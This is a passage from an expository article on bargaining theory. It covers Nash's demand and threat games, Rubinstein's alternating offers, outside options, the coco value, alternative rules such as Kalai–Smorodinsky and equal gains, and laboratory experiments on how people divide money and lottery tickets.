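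Treutlein assumes that each party's action adds a separate amount to everyone's utility. The outcome is then on the Pareto frontier if all parties maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, with positive weights. Some parties could do better without making others worse off if any two parties use different weights and the set of contributions each party can make has a smooth boundary.

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goals gives her one unit of utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, and either of them must spend x²/2 units of resources to give him x units of utility. If each serves only their own goals, Alice gets 10 units of utility and Bob gets about 3.16. At the Nash point, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's goals. Alice gains about 1.31 and Bob about 0.68, so the implied rate is about 1.92 units of Alice's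 utility for one of Bob's. If Alice and Bob know this rate, each can work out their own part alone by spending on Bob's goals until another unit of utility for him would take more than 1.92 units of resources.

Different rates lead to waste. If Alice uses a rate of 1 and Bob a rate of 3, they give Bob 1 + 3 = 4 units and reduce Alice's payoff by 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, to 10. If both use a rate of 2, Bob still gets 4 units, but Alice's payoff falls by 4, to 11. At a corner, small differences do no harm. Bill could use a rate of 2.2 and Jack 2.8, and they would still make the same trade.

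The parties still have to settle on the same weights. Caspar Oesterheld suggested scaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance and adding them. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than without any cooperation. In a counterexample with four possible outcomes, the utilities are (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2), and the parties get (0, 0) if each acts alone. The two parties' utilities already have the same variance, so scaling doesn't change which sum is largest. The outcome with the largest sum is (−1, 3), which is worse for the first party than no cooperation. This game is a poor test of a bargaining rule, because no outcome gives the first party a gain. But the objection would still hold if we added an outcome worth 0.1 to each party, since (−1, 3) would still have the largest sum.

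Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it. The Nash point might serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. Its axioms are simple, and other reasoners might well discover them independently. Treutlein describes this as a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a result of game theory. Coordinating on the Nash point requires each party to estimate what the others want and can do, and to assume the same disagreement point. Without negotiation, it is unclear what that point should be. It might be the outcome if each party pursues its own goals, or the outcome if each chooses the action that would most improve its bargaining position.

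## Threats, demands and offers: the Nash product from strategic play

We can model a negotiation between two parties as a game in which each makes whatever demand, offer or threat serves it best. Neither has to care about fairness or accept Nash's axioms, yet several such games lead to the Nash point. Nash (1953) gave the first of them in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, recount that theorists at first kept axioms and strategic models largely apart. Many of them took up what they now call the Nash program only in the 1970s. This program attempts to derive cooperative solutions from games in which every step of the negotiation is a move.

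### Two demands at once

In Nash's demand game, each party demands a level of utility without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands are feasible together, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, each gets its disagreement utility.

Suppose Ruth and Omar play this game over the 100 units of cash, where Ruth's utility is the amount she gets and Omar's is the square root of his amount. If Ruth expects Omar to demand 50 units, she should also demand 50, because a smaller demand wastes cash and a larger one leaves them both with nothing. The same reasoning applies to Omar, so demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium. So are demands of 90 and 10, and every other division of the whole sum. Both demanding all 100 units is also an equilibrium, even though they get nothing, because neither can gain by changing only their own demand.

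Nash narrowed this down by making the parties slightly unsure where the edge of the feasible set lies. Let P(u₁, u₂) be the probability that a pair of demands is feasible, and set both disagreement utilities to zero. The first party chooses u₁ to maximise u₁·P(u₁, u₂), and the second chooses u₂ to maximise u₂·P(u₁, u₂). Raising a demand by 1 per cent brings 1 per cent more if the deal goes through, but makes a deal less likely. At an equilibrium these effects balance, so a 1 per cent rise in either demand lowers the probability by about 1 per cent.

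So a small rise in one demand and an equal percentage fall in the other leave both the probability that the demands are feasible and their product unchanged. The equilibrium therefore has the largest product of all pairs of demands with the same probability of being feasible. As the uncertainty shrinks, these pairs approach the frontier, and the equilibrium approaches the Nash point.

For example, suppose the cash available follows a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 1. Omar needs 2 per cent more cash to raise his utility by 1 per cent, so the two effects balance for both only if Ruth demands twice as much as he does. They demand about 65.0 and 32.5 units, and the cash falls short about once in 200 times. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they demand 66.4 and 33.2, close to the Nash point's division of 66.7 and 33.3.

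The probability has to fall smoothly. If the amount is equally likely to be anything from 95 to 105 units, the chance of failure abruptly starts to rise once the demands total more than 95. Every division of 95 units that gives Ruth at least 10 and Omar at least 5 is then an equilibrium. Eric van Damme later gave a precise version of Nash's argument, which *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi, 2026) restates. Van Damme called an equilibrium essential if every way of smoothing the game, within a broad class, leaves some equilibrium close to it, and only the Nash point is essential.

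Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics but could not see why it was relevant. In *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) quote this doubt and add another. They show that for any bargaining weights, a suitable class of smoothings makes the weighted Nash point the only stable equilibrium. The two parties' payoffs then fall at different rates as their demands move beyond the feasible set. For example, to get an equal division of the cash, Ruth would have to think a shortfall about twice as likely as Omar does.

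Duman and Trockel conclude that the unweighted Nash point is no more stable than the weighted ones. This is correct, but the unweighted point is still the natural one if the uncertainty concerns something external, such as the amount of cash in a locked box, and both parties have the same information about it. If their information differs, there is less reason to expect the unweighted point.

In a model that Harsanyi built on the work of the economist Frederik Zeuthen, parties whose demands clash can still concede. Suppose Ruth demands 80 units and Omar demands 60. Ruth would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of breakdown to get 80 instead of the 40 that Omar's demand leaves her. Omar would accept only up to about 42 per cent to get 60 instead of 20. Zeuthen's principle is that the party less willing to risk breakdown concedes, so Omar gives way. The party that concedes is always the one whose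 proposal has the smaller Nash product, here 310 for Omar's against 358 for Ruth's. If each concession is small, the demands meet at the Nash point. But Zeuthen's principle is an assumption added to the game, which also has equilibria in which Ruth gives way.

### Taking turns to make offers

Simultaneous demands work only if neither party can go back on them. Binmore and colleagues, following Thomas Schelling, point out that people find it hard to commit to a final offer. If Omar refuses Ruth's "last" offer, she will usually want to go on talking.

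In the alternating-offers game, Ruth proposes a division and Omar accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he makes the next proposal, and they keep taking turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Ingolf Ståhl first studied games of this kind, and Ariel Rubinstein solved this version in 1982. To exclude empty threats, Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's plan is still the best one for that party after any sequence of offers and refusals.

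The parties need some reason to settle. Suppose that after each refusal the talks break down with probability p, and let utilities be zero if they do. Ruth always proposes the pair of utilities (x₁, x₂), and Omar always proposes (y₁, y₂). If Omar refuses Ruth's offer, he has a chance of 1 − p of making his own, which Ruth will accept. Refusing is therefore worth (1 − p)y₂ to him. Ruth offers him exactly this, because a lower offer would fail and a higher one would be needlessly generous. Omar works out his offer to her in the same way, so

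y₁ = (1 − p)x₁ and x₂ = (1 − p)y₂.

Multiplying Ruth's utility from her own proposal by Omar's gives

x₁x₂ = x₁(1 − p)y₂ = y₁y₂.

The two proposals have the same Nash product. Both lie on the frontier, where the product rises up to the Nash point and falls after it, so the Nash point lies between them. The gap between Ruth's utilities from the two proposals is p·x₁, which shrinks to zero as p does, so both proposals converge to the Nash point. The derivation doesn't depend on the frontier's particular shape, so it covers the curve of the cash division, the corner at the lake and a straight line.

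For the cash, the two conditions give these results:

| Chance of breakdown after each refusal | Ruth's share if she offers first | Ruth's share if Omar offers first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.7 | 42.9 |
| 10% | 70.1 | 63.1 |
| 1% | 67.0 | 66.3 |

The first offer is always accepted, so the talks never break down. Making the first offer is a large advantage when a refusal carries a high risk of ending the talks, but almost no advantage when that risk is small.

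There is no other equilibrium because the lower and upper limits on what Ruth can expect when she proposes converge to the same figure. Suppose the chance of breakdown is 10 per cent. When Omar proposes, he can get at most all 100 units, which are worth 10 to him. Ruth therefore never has to offer him a utility of more than 9, or 81 units, so she can be sure of 19 when she proposes. But then Omar must offer her at least 17.1 units, which leaves him at most 82.9. Repeating the reasoning raises Ruth's guaranteed share to about 32.9, then to about 42.9, and eventually to 70.1. The same argument, starting from the most she could hope for, lowers the upper limit to 70.1.

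Delay can take the place of the risk of breakdown. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied both versions and found that each leads to the Nash point as the incentive to settle becomes negligible. In the version with delay, each party values an agreement less the later it comes. If the first party's discount rate is r₁ and the second's is r₂, the limit maximises the weighted product

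u₁^(1/r₁) · u₂^(1/r₂),

so the more patient party has more weight. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, works out the case where both value the good linearly. The first party's share is then r₂/(r₁ + r₂). If Ruth discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and Omar at 10, Ruth gets two thirds.

These weights depend on how we describe the parties' preferences. In this version, utility describes choices between dated sums of money rather than between gambles, and the same choices fit more than one combination of utility function and discount rate. Someone who values cash by its square root and counts each year's delay as a 10 per cent loss makes the same choices as someone who values cash linearly and counts it as a 19 per cent loss, because 0.9² = 0.81. We can therefore describe Omar as either having diminishing returns to cash or being roughly twice as impatient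 as Ruth. Switching between these descriptions changes his bargaining weight but not the predicted division.

Two variations show how much the result depends on the details. In the first, each party instead loses a fixed sum with every round. When Ruth proposes first, she gets everything if her cost is lower than Omar's, but only an amount equal to his cost if hers is higher. If the costs are equal and fairly small, there are many equilibria, some with costly delays before an agreement. In the second, two equally patient people divide a dollar in whole cents, and waiting one round costs each of them less than 1 per cent of what they expect to get. That is less than a cent, so each can credibly refuse to give up even one cent, and any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think that people usually distinguish amounts more finely than such small delays, in which case the problem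 disappears.

### Outside options are not disagreement points

The axioms take the disagreement point as given, but talks can fail in different ways. They can continue forever, an outside event can end them, or one party can leave to take a better offer. The strategic models represent each of these differently.

If the main pressure to settle is the risk that an outside event will end the talks, the disagreement point is what the parties would get after that event, and their weights are equal. If the main pressure is impatience, the disagreement point is what they get while the talks continue, and their weights reflect their patience. When both matter, the disagreement point and the weights depend on the yearly rate at which talks break down, h, and each party's discount rate, rᵢ. If party i gets utility bᵢ after a breakdown and zero from endless talks, its disagreement utility is h·bᵢ/(h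 + rᵢ) and its weight is proportional to 1/(h + rᵢ). With h at 10 per cent, a party that also discounts at 10 per cent has a disagreement utility equal to half its breakdown utility. For a party that discounts at 30 per cent, the fraction is a quarter, and its weight is half that of the first party.

An offer from somebody else works differently. Suppose Omar values cash linearly, as Ruth does, and the two are equally patient, so they would divide the 100 units equally. Ruth then finds someone who would give her 40 units if she left the talks. If we used those 40 units as her disagreement utility, Nash's rule would give her 70. But in the alternating-offers game she still gets 50, because Omar knows she won't give up 50 units to collect 40. If her outside offer were 60, Omar would have to match it, and she would get 60 rather than the 80 that Nash's rule would give her with a disagreement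 utility of 60.

Binmore and colleagues note that models of wage negotiations often ignore this distinction. Suppose a worker brings the firm 1,000 a week when working, gets 100 a week in strike pay when on strike, and could earn 400 a week elsewhere. If the firm gets nothing during a strike, the strike incomes are the disagreement point and Nash's rule gives a wage of 550. The other job makes no difference because it pays less than 550. Using 400 as the worker's disagreement utility would give a wage of 700. That would be right only if the pressure to settle came from the risk of an event, such as a plant closure, that would force the worker to take the other job.

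This principle also depends on when a party can leave. In the standard model, Ruth can leave only after refusing an offer from Omar, so he always has a last chance to keep her. Avner Shaked found several equilibria when a party can leave just after the other refuses its offer, as in deals that traders close quickly by telephone. Ruth can then present her offer as final, and in some of the equilibria Omar believes her. The principle therefore fits a face-to-face negotiation better than a telephone market where a trader can leave as soon as an offer is refused.

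### Letting the parties choose their threats

So far the parties have had no influence over what happens if the talks fail. In his 1953 paper, Nash let each party first commit to a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement point. The parties then play the smoothed demand game, which leads to the Nash point.

Every agreement in the second stage lies on the frontier, so any agreement that is better for one party is worse for the other. The choice of threats is therefore a game of pure conflict. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

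If the parties can pay each other, the calculation is short. Let s be the largest total they can achieve, and let the threats give them t₁ and t₂. Nash's rule splits the surplus equally, so the first party gets

t₁ + (s − t₁ − t₂)/2 = s/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2.

The total s is fixed, so the first party wants the difference t₁ − t₂ to be as large as possible, and the second wants it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann proved that every such finite game has a value, the amount that the first side can guarantee on average and the second can hold it to. If the value of this one is d, the payoffs are

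s/2 + d/2 for the first party and s/2 − d/2 for the second.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that other theories of threats, including Raiffa's and Selten's, give the same answer when payments are possible. They call this answer the coco value, for "cooperative-competitive", because we can split any two-party game into a cooperative game and a competitive one. In the cooperative game, both parties receive the average of their original payoffs, so their interests are identical. In the competitive game, each receives half the difference between its own original payoff and the other's. Adding the best result of the cooperative game to the value of the competitive game gives the payoffs above.

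### Two hot-dog vendors

Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each day, both choose between the airport, with 80 customers, and the beach, with 200. The first vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Their daily profits are:

| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
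|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First vendor at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach wherever the other goes, so without an agreement they both go there and earn 300 and 100. They could earn 680 in total if the second vendor went to the airport.

Suppose the two vendors can make binding agreements but cannot pay each other. The frontier runs from (240, 200) to (600, 80), and along it the first vendor gains 3 dollars for every dollar the second loses. With (300, 100) as the disagreement point, the product of their gains is largest at the midpoint, (420, 140), where the first vendor gains 120 dollars and the second gains 40. The vendors can reach this point by tossing a coin each morning to decide who gets the beach.

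If they can pay each other, the first vendor always takes the beach. For the threats, we subtract the second vendor's profit from the first's in each cell:

| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | 80 | 40 |
| First vendor at the beach | 520 | 200 |

The first vendor wants a large difference d between their payoffs, and the second wants a small one. Both threaten to go to the beach, so d is 200. With s at 680, the first vendor gets 340 + 100 = 440 and the second gets 340 − 100 = 240. To reach these payoffs, the first vendor earns 600 at the beach and pays the second 160 to stay at the airport.

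Payments help both vendors, although they made Bill worse off in his trade with Jack. When the vendors could not pay each other, they spent half of the days on an arrangement that produced only 440 dollars in total instead of 680. Avoiding this loss lets both vendors gain, the second by 100 dollars and the first by only 20.

### Finding the weights and the threats together

With payments, finding the best threats takes one linear program, a problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints, for which fast methods exist. Let Dᵢⱼ be the first party's payoff minus the second's when the first takes action i and the second takes action j. The first party chooses the probability pᵢ of each of its actions so as to

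maximise v, subject to Σᵢ pᵢDᵢⱼ ≥ v for every j,

where the probabilities add up to 1. The largest v is d. Finding s only requires looking for the cell with the largest total. Kalai and Kalai conclude that we can compute the solution in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table.

Without payments, we can use Shapley's lambda-transfer method. For weights λ₁ and λ₂, let s be the largest value of λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ and let d be the value of the zero-sum game in λ₁u₁ − λ₂u₂. The weighted payoffs are again s/2 + d/2 and s/2 − d/2, and we choose the weights so that the parties can reach these payoffs without a transfer. Kohlberg and Neyman note that for two parties this gives the same result as Nash's game with threats.

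For the vendors, the frontier suggests a weight of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. In the four cells of the profit table, the weighted difference is then 0 if both are at the airport, 0 if both are at the beach, 360 if only the first is at the beach and −360 if only the second is. Both still threaten to go to the beach, so d is 0. The largest weighted total is 840. Each vendor gets a weighted payoff of 420, which is 420 dollars for the first and 140 for the second, as before. Other weights fail:

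| Weight on the second vendor's profit | s | d | Resulting profits | Possible without payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 680 | 200 | 440, 240 | No |
| 2 | 760 | 100 | 430, 165 | No |
| 3 | 840 | 0 | 420, 140 | Yes |
| 4 | 1,040 | −100 | 470, 142.5 | No |

In general we don't know the weights in advance. They depend on where the agreement lies on the frontier, which depends on the threats, and the best threats depend on the weights. The unknown weights multiply the unknown probabilities in the threats, so a single linear program cannot find both.

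The search is still manageable if the payoff table is finite. The frontier then consists of straight segments, fewer than the table has cells, and each segment has its own exchange rate and therefore its own weights. For each segment, we can solve the linear program with these weights and check where the resulting payoffs fall. If they are on the segment, they are the solution. If they lie beyond one end, we move to the next segment in that direction. If the results for two neighbouring segments both point towards the corner between them, some weights in between give exactly that corner, so the corner is the solution. If the search points past an end of the frontier, that endpoint is the solution.

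In the holiday example, staying at home is the only possible threat, and the solution is at a corner. Between the mountains and the lake, the weights are 2 for Ruth and 5 for Omar, and an equal split of the weighted total would give Ruth a gain of 11 and Omar a gain of 4.4. This point is past the lake, where Ruth gains only 7. Between the lake and the coast, the weights are 4 and 3, and an equal split would give gains of 5.75 and about 7.67, which is past the lake in the other direction. The solution is therefore the lake.

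Without payments, the calculation therefore takes at most one linear program for each segment instead of one in total, and the time needed is still polynomial in the size of the table. But a game with a short description can have an enormous table. Kalai and Kalai give chess as an example of a zero-sum game whose value cannot feasibly be computed, so the calculation for chess is impractical with or without payments.

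### Should an agreement reward threats?

The hot-dog vendors only threaten to do what they would do anyway, but a party can also threaten to do something just to hurt the other. Suppose Ruth and Omar both value money linearly and would divide 100 units equally. Omar then buys loudspeakers to disturb Ruth. Using them would leave her 40 units worse off and him 10. If he can commit to using them unless they agree, d (Ruth's disagreement payoff minus Omar's) falls from 0 to −30. Ruth then gets 35 units and Omar 65, and Omar never has to switch the loudspeakers on. He would pay up to 15 units for them, and Ruth would have a reason to buy her own.

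The rule does limit such threats. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, stress that it takes account of the harm that "spoilers" do to themselves. If the loudspeakers left Omar 40 units worse off and Ruth 10, threatening to use them would only weaken his position. But the rule does not protect against someone who can do great harm to others with little harm to himself.

One response is to count only threats that a party would want to carry out. The disagreement point must then be an equilibrium of the game that the parties play if the talks fail. Omar would leave the loudspeakers off in that game, since using them would leave him 10 units worse off, so the division would go back to 50 each. This means giving up one of the axioms from which Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value, that an additional option never makes a party worse off. They defend the axiom by arguing that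 an arbitrator should not punish parties for revealing their options, because more options may allow a larger total.

The axiom is doubtful when a lack of options is an advantage. If Omar and Ruth are driving toward a narrow bridge from opposite sides and his brakes have failed, she will let him cross first. If his brakes work, she can reasonably ask him to give way half the time.

Using an equilibrium as the disagreement point is difficult because a game may have several, and choosing among them is another bargaining problem. Allowing correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal assigns each party an action and neither gains by ignoring it, makes an equilibrium easy to compute but adds to the number of candidates. Tiny differences in effort can also change the result substantially. Suppose Omar has baked a loaf that is worth 4 to Ruth and nothing to him. If handing it over takes him slight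 effort, he will keep it when the talks fail, and an equal split of the surplus gives him a price of about 2. If throwing it away takes slightly more effort than handing it over, he will give it to her when the talks fail, and the price drops to almost nothing.

A rule that resists threats more strongly would give Omar almost nothing in either case, because he loses nothing by parting with the loaf. But then he cannot recover what he spent on flour, unless he and Ruth agree on a price before he bakes. We cannot tell from a table of payoffs whether someone is a baker who refuses to sell below cost or an extortionist who threatens to destroy something another person values. To protect the baker without rewarding the extortionist, we also need to know how each came to be in that position.

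Nash's use of threats can be defended as a way to predict agreements, because the power to do harm often affects what people agree to, and a theory that left it out would misstate their bargaining positions. This defence holds only where the parties can bind themselves to their threats. If Omar has signed a contract that obliges him to run the loudspeakers if the talks fail, Ruth should expect to accept worse terms. If he merely says he will, she can wait for the talks to fail and see whether he is willing to lose 10 units for no gain. An arbitrator has a further reason to ignore the loudspeakers even when the threat is binding, since a ruling that rewards Omar for them encourages others to buy them too.

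## Other rules for choosing the outcome, and what experiments show

An arbitrator who has chosen a disagreement point still needs a rule for selecting the agreement. There are several alternatives to Nash's rule, each of which violates at least one of his axioms but has some other advantage.

### Four other rules

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used different axioms to derive another rule. It gives both parties the same fraction of their best gains, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's best gain is the most it could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. In the holiday example, Ruth's best gain is 10, at the coast, and Omar's is 8, in the mountains. If they go to the coast with probability 1/16 and otherwise to the lake, Ruth gains 7.19 on average and Omar gains 5.75, about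 72 per cent of the best gain for each.

Changing the units does not affect these fractions, but removing a holiday from the options can, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the mountains close, Omar's best gain is smaller and the chance of the coast rises to 31 per cent. Omar therefore concedes something, which he did not have to do under Nash's rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does satisfy a form of monotonicity, which requires that better options for a party do not leave that party worse off.

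The equal-gains rule, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, gives both parties the same gain and makes it as large as possible. Ruth and Omar would go to the mountains with probability 1/7 and otherwise to the lake, and each would gain about 6.29. The rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and a stronger form of monotonicity, under which neither party loses when the feasible set grows. But it violates independence of units. Doubling all of Omar's utilities changes the 1/7 chance of the mountains to a 5/11 chance of the coast, although his preferences are the same. The rule therefore makes sense only if the parties have a common scale, such as money.

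The plain-sum rule picks the largest total gain, so it also depends on the units. Its advantage is that a plan made under uncertainty doesn't need to be revised later. If Ruth and Omar have to plan before they know whether the lake will be open, the plan with the largest expected total consists of the best choice for each case. Under Nash's rule, a large gain for Ruth in one case can balance a large gain for Omar in the other, so the best plan may not contain the best choice for either case.

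The scaled-sum rule sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 at its best gain, and adds the two. This restores independence of units but gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing a holiday from the options can change a party's scale. The rule can also neglect one party almost completely. Suppose Ruth's favourite holiday gives her a gain of 100 and Omar 1, while Omar's favourite gives him 100 and Ruth nothing. The scaled totals are 1.01 and 1, so the rule always selects Ruth's favourite. Nash's rule would give each of them a roughly even chance of getting their favourite. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, uses an example of this form to show how much the scaled sum can differ from the other rules.

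### The barter deal under each rule

In Bill and Jack's trade without money, Bill's best gain is 18 and Jack's is 8.5. The rules give these results:

| Rule | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Total | What Jack ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 12 | 5 | 17 | Book, whip, bat, hat and ball |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 11.17 | 5.28 | 16.45 | The same and a 14% chance of the knife |
| Equal gains | 6.75 | 6.75 | 13.5 | The same and an 87.5% chance of the knife |
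| Scaled sum | 12 | 5 | 17 | The same as under Nash's rule |
| Plain sum | 14 to 18 | 4 to 0 | 18 | Book and at least one of the whip, bat and hat |

The equal-gains rule is the most expensive here. Compared with Nash's rule, it takes 5.25 from Bill to give Jack 1.75.

Most of these differences disappear if Bill and Jack can pay each other freely. The most either can gain is then the whole surplus of 18, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules both give each of them 9, as Nash's rule does. The two sum rules require only that the gains total 18 and leave the division open.

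Even when the parties cannot pay each other, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule agree if the frontier is a straight line between the parties' best gains, because both pick its midpoint whatever the slope. The equal-gains rule picks a different point unless the slope is −1. For example, the two hot-dog vendors gain 120 and 40 dollars a day under the first two rules, but 60 dollars each under equal gains.

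Steinerberger calculated how much the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can differ when each party's best gain is 1. They differ most when Omar can have his best gain as long as Ruth takes no more than half of hers, and he loses 2 for every 1 she gains beyond that. Nash's rule then gives Ruth 1/2 and Omar 1, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them 2/3. Neither rule ever leaves a party with less than half of its best gain.

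### When better options make someone worse off

The usual objection to Nash's rule is that it is not monotonic. Suppose the holidays give Ruth and Omar these gains:

| Holiday | Ruth's gain | Omar's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 0 |
| Lake | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Mountains | 0 | 10 |

Nash's rule picks the lake. A climbing centre then opens on the coast and raises Omar's gain there from 0 to 7. The product is now 70 for the coast and 56.25 for the lake, so the rule picks the coast. Omar now gains 7 instead of 7.5, so he is worse off because one of the holidays became better for him. If he had known how they would decide, he would have had a reason to oppose the climbing centre.

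Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom rules this out. It requires that Omar not end up with less than before if Ruth's best possible gain stays the same and, for every gain she might have, he can now get at least as much as before. Their rule chooses the coast with probability 10/13 and the mountains otherwise, so each gains about 7.69.

A defender of Nash's rule can reply that Ruth now has a better case for going to the coast. Before the climbing centre opened, going there would have left Omar with no gain. Now it would reduce his gain by 7 per cent and raise Ruth's by a third. This defence is fair if an agreement should depend on how much a party would lose by conceding at the time. It is less convincing if the parties can influence their own options, because a rule that leaves Omar worse off when his options improve gives him a reason to prevent the improvement.

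The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule ensures that a party doesn't lose when more outcomes become possible only if the other party's best gain stays the same. When Bill and Jack start to use money, Jack's best gain rises from 8.5 to 18, and Bill's gain under this rule falls from 11.17 to 9. Money also lowers Bill's gain under Nash's rule, but under equal gains it raises his gain from 6.75 to 9.

No fully efficient rule can guarantee that adding options never leaves either party worse off. Suppose Ruth can gain up to 60 and Omar up to 30, and neither has to give anything up for the other. An efficient rule must pick (60, 30). If the limits are reversed, it must pick (30, 60). Now suppose they can choose either situation or a lottery between them. Ruth must gain at least 60 to do as well as in the first situation, and Omar must gain at least 60 to do as well as in the second, but their gains can add up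 to at most 90. The equal-gains rule provides the guarantee but is not fully efficient. In the first situation it picks (30, 30), although Ruth could gain 60 without reducing Omar's gain.

### Chips and lottery tickets

Most laboratory tests of these rules pay participants in money, which gives them a common scale that Nash's rule does not use. In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) had 60 male students bargain in pairs across a table. Ten of the pairs had a dollar to divide, and all split it equally, as efficiency and symmetry require.

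Another ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. If utility equals money, this is the first problem with the payoffs multiplied by 1.2 and 0.6, so by independence of units Nash's rule predicts 30 chips each, worth 60 cents and 30 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so that both earned 40 cents.

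But utility may not equal money. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf dealt with part of this problem in a 1979 experiment, which they describe in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). Pairs of players divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize. Someone who cares only about their own prize has a utility equal to their chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk. Nash's rule predicts 50 tickets each, regardless of the prizes.

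When the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, the result depended on what the players knew. In eight pairs where each player knew only their own prize, the player with the smaller prize got an average of 2.5 fewer tickets than the other player, close to an equal split. In eleven pairs where both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got an average of 34.6 more tickets than the other. Dividing the expected money equally would have required a difference of 50 tickets.

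The result for the eight pairs is consistent with Nash's rule, but those players may have divided the tickets equally because tickets were all they could compare. Roth and Malouf tested this with chips, in games where one player could have at most 150 chips and the other at most 75, and the first player gave up two chips for every chip the second received. If utility is linear in money, Nash's rule predicts 75 chips for the first player and 37.5 for the second. Players who did not know the value of each other's chips usually took 50 each. When both players knew that one side's chips were worth three times as much as the other's, 37 of 41 efficient agreements fell between an equal split of chips and an equal split of money, inclusive.

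People therefore seem to look for something they can divide equally, and they prefer to divide money equally if they can see the amounts. This is strong evidence against using Nash's rule to predict how people will divide visible sums of money, but weaker evidence against the axiom itself. If Ruth dislikes earning more than Omar, her utility depends on his earnings as well as her own, and Nash's rule applied to her real utilities might pick equal money. Lottery tickets remove the effect of risk aversion but not the effect of such concerns. Even a player who does not know the value of the other's chips may assume they are worth the same as their own.

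### Buyers with too little money

Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021), in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, tested the rules with and without a limit on payments. In their experiment, 150 students bargained for 30 rounds each, keeping the role of buyer or seller throughout. In each round, a pair had two minutes to agree on how much the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. Each token paid took one point from the buyer and gave one to the seller. Each extra unit produced gave the buyer fewer points than the one before and took more from the seller. The largest possible combined gain was 103 points.

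Buyers had 315, 60 or 30 tokens. With 315 they could pay for any sensible deal, so utility in points was transferable. With fewer, the buyer soon ran out of tokens, and the seller could gain more only by producing less. These were the predicted and average actual gains, in points:

| Buyer's tokens | Nash: buyer, seller | Equal gains: buyer, seller | Actual: buyer, seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51, 51 |
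| 60 | 58, 33 | 42, 42 | 42, 41 |
| 30 | 54, 19 | 26, 26 | 28, 25 |

Nash's rule and the equal-gains rule predict the same outcome when payments are unrestricted, and the students reached it. When the two rules predicted different outcomes, the students followed equal gains. Steinerberger cites this experiment as evidence for something close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but with 30 tokens that rule would give the buyer about 57 points and the seller about 18, which is even further from the actual result than the outcome under Nash's rule.

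The predictions also show the monotonicity problem in a market. Under Nash's rule, a buyer does better with 60 tokens than with 315, so a buyer with 315 would gain by bringing fewer. Under equal gains, more money always helps until the two parties can achieve the largest total.

Equality, however, reduced the total gain. With 30 tokens, the students' deals produced about 53 points in total, compared with 73 under Nash's rule. Buyers got 26 points less than under that rule, while sellers got only about 6 more. The screen may have encouraged equal splits, since it showed both parties' points for any proposal and made such splits easy to find.

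### The price of equality

In the experiments with chips and tokens, players could adjust the division in small steps. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) instead gave pairs drawn from 112 participants two or three fixed contracts to choose from. Each pair had two minutes to chat and could not transfer money. If they did not agree, they earned nothing in that round. Each participant played 22 games, three of which were chosen at random for payment at 20 points to the pound.

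In one set of games, the pair could choose an equal contract or one of two unequal ones, which gave 120 points to one player and 40 to the other. In a matching set, only one of the unequal contracts was available. The table shows how many pairs agreed on the equal contract:

| Equal contract | With both unequal contracts | With only one |
|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 95% | 93% |
| 70 each | 83% | 91% |
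| 60 each | 79% | 64% |
| 50 each | 46% | 32% |
| 40 each | 4% | 5% |
| 30 each | 7% | 0% |

If utility equals money and the pair must pick a contract outright, Nash's rule predicts the equal contract when it offers each person 70 or more and an unequal one when it offers 60 or less, because 40 × 120 is more than 60 × 60 but less than 70 × 70. In the experiment, choices of the equal contract declined gradually. Galeotti and colleagues point out that Nash's rule could produce this pattern if people differ in how much they care about equality or the total payoff.

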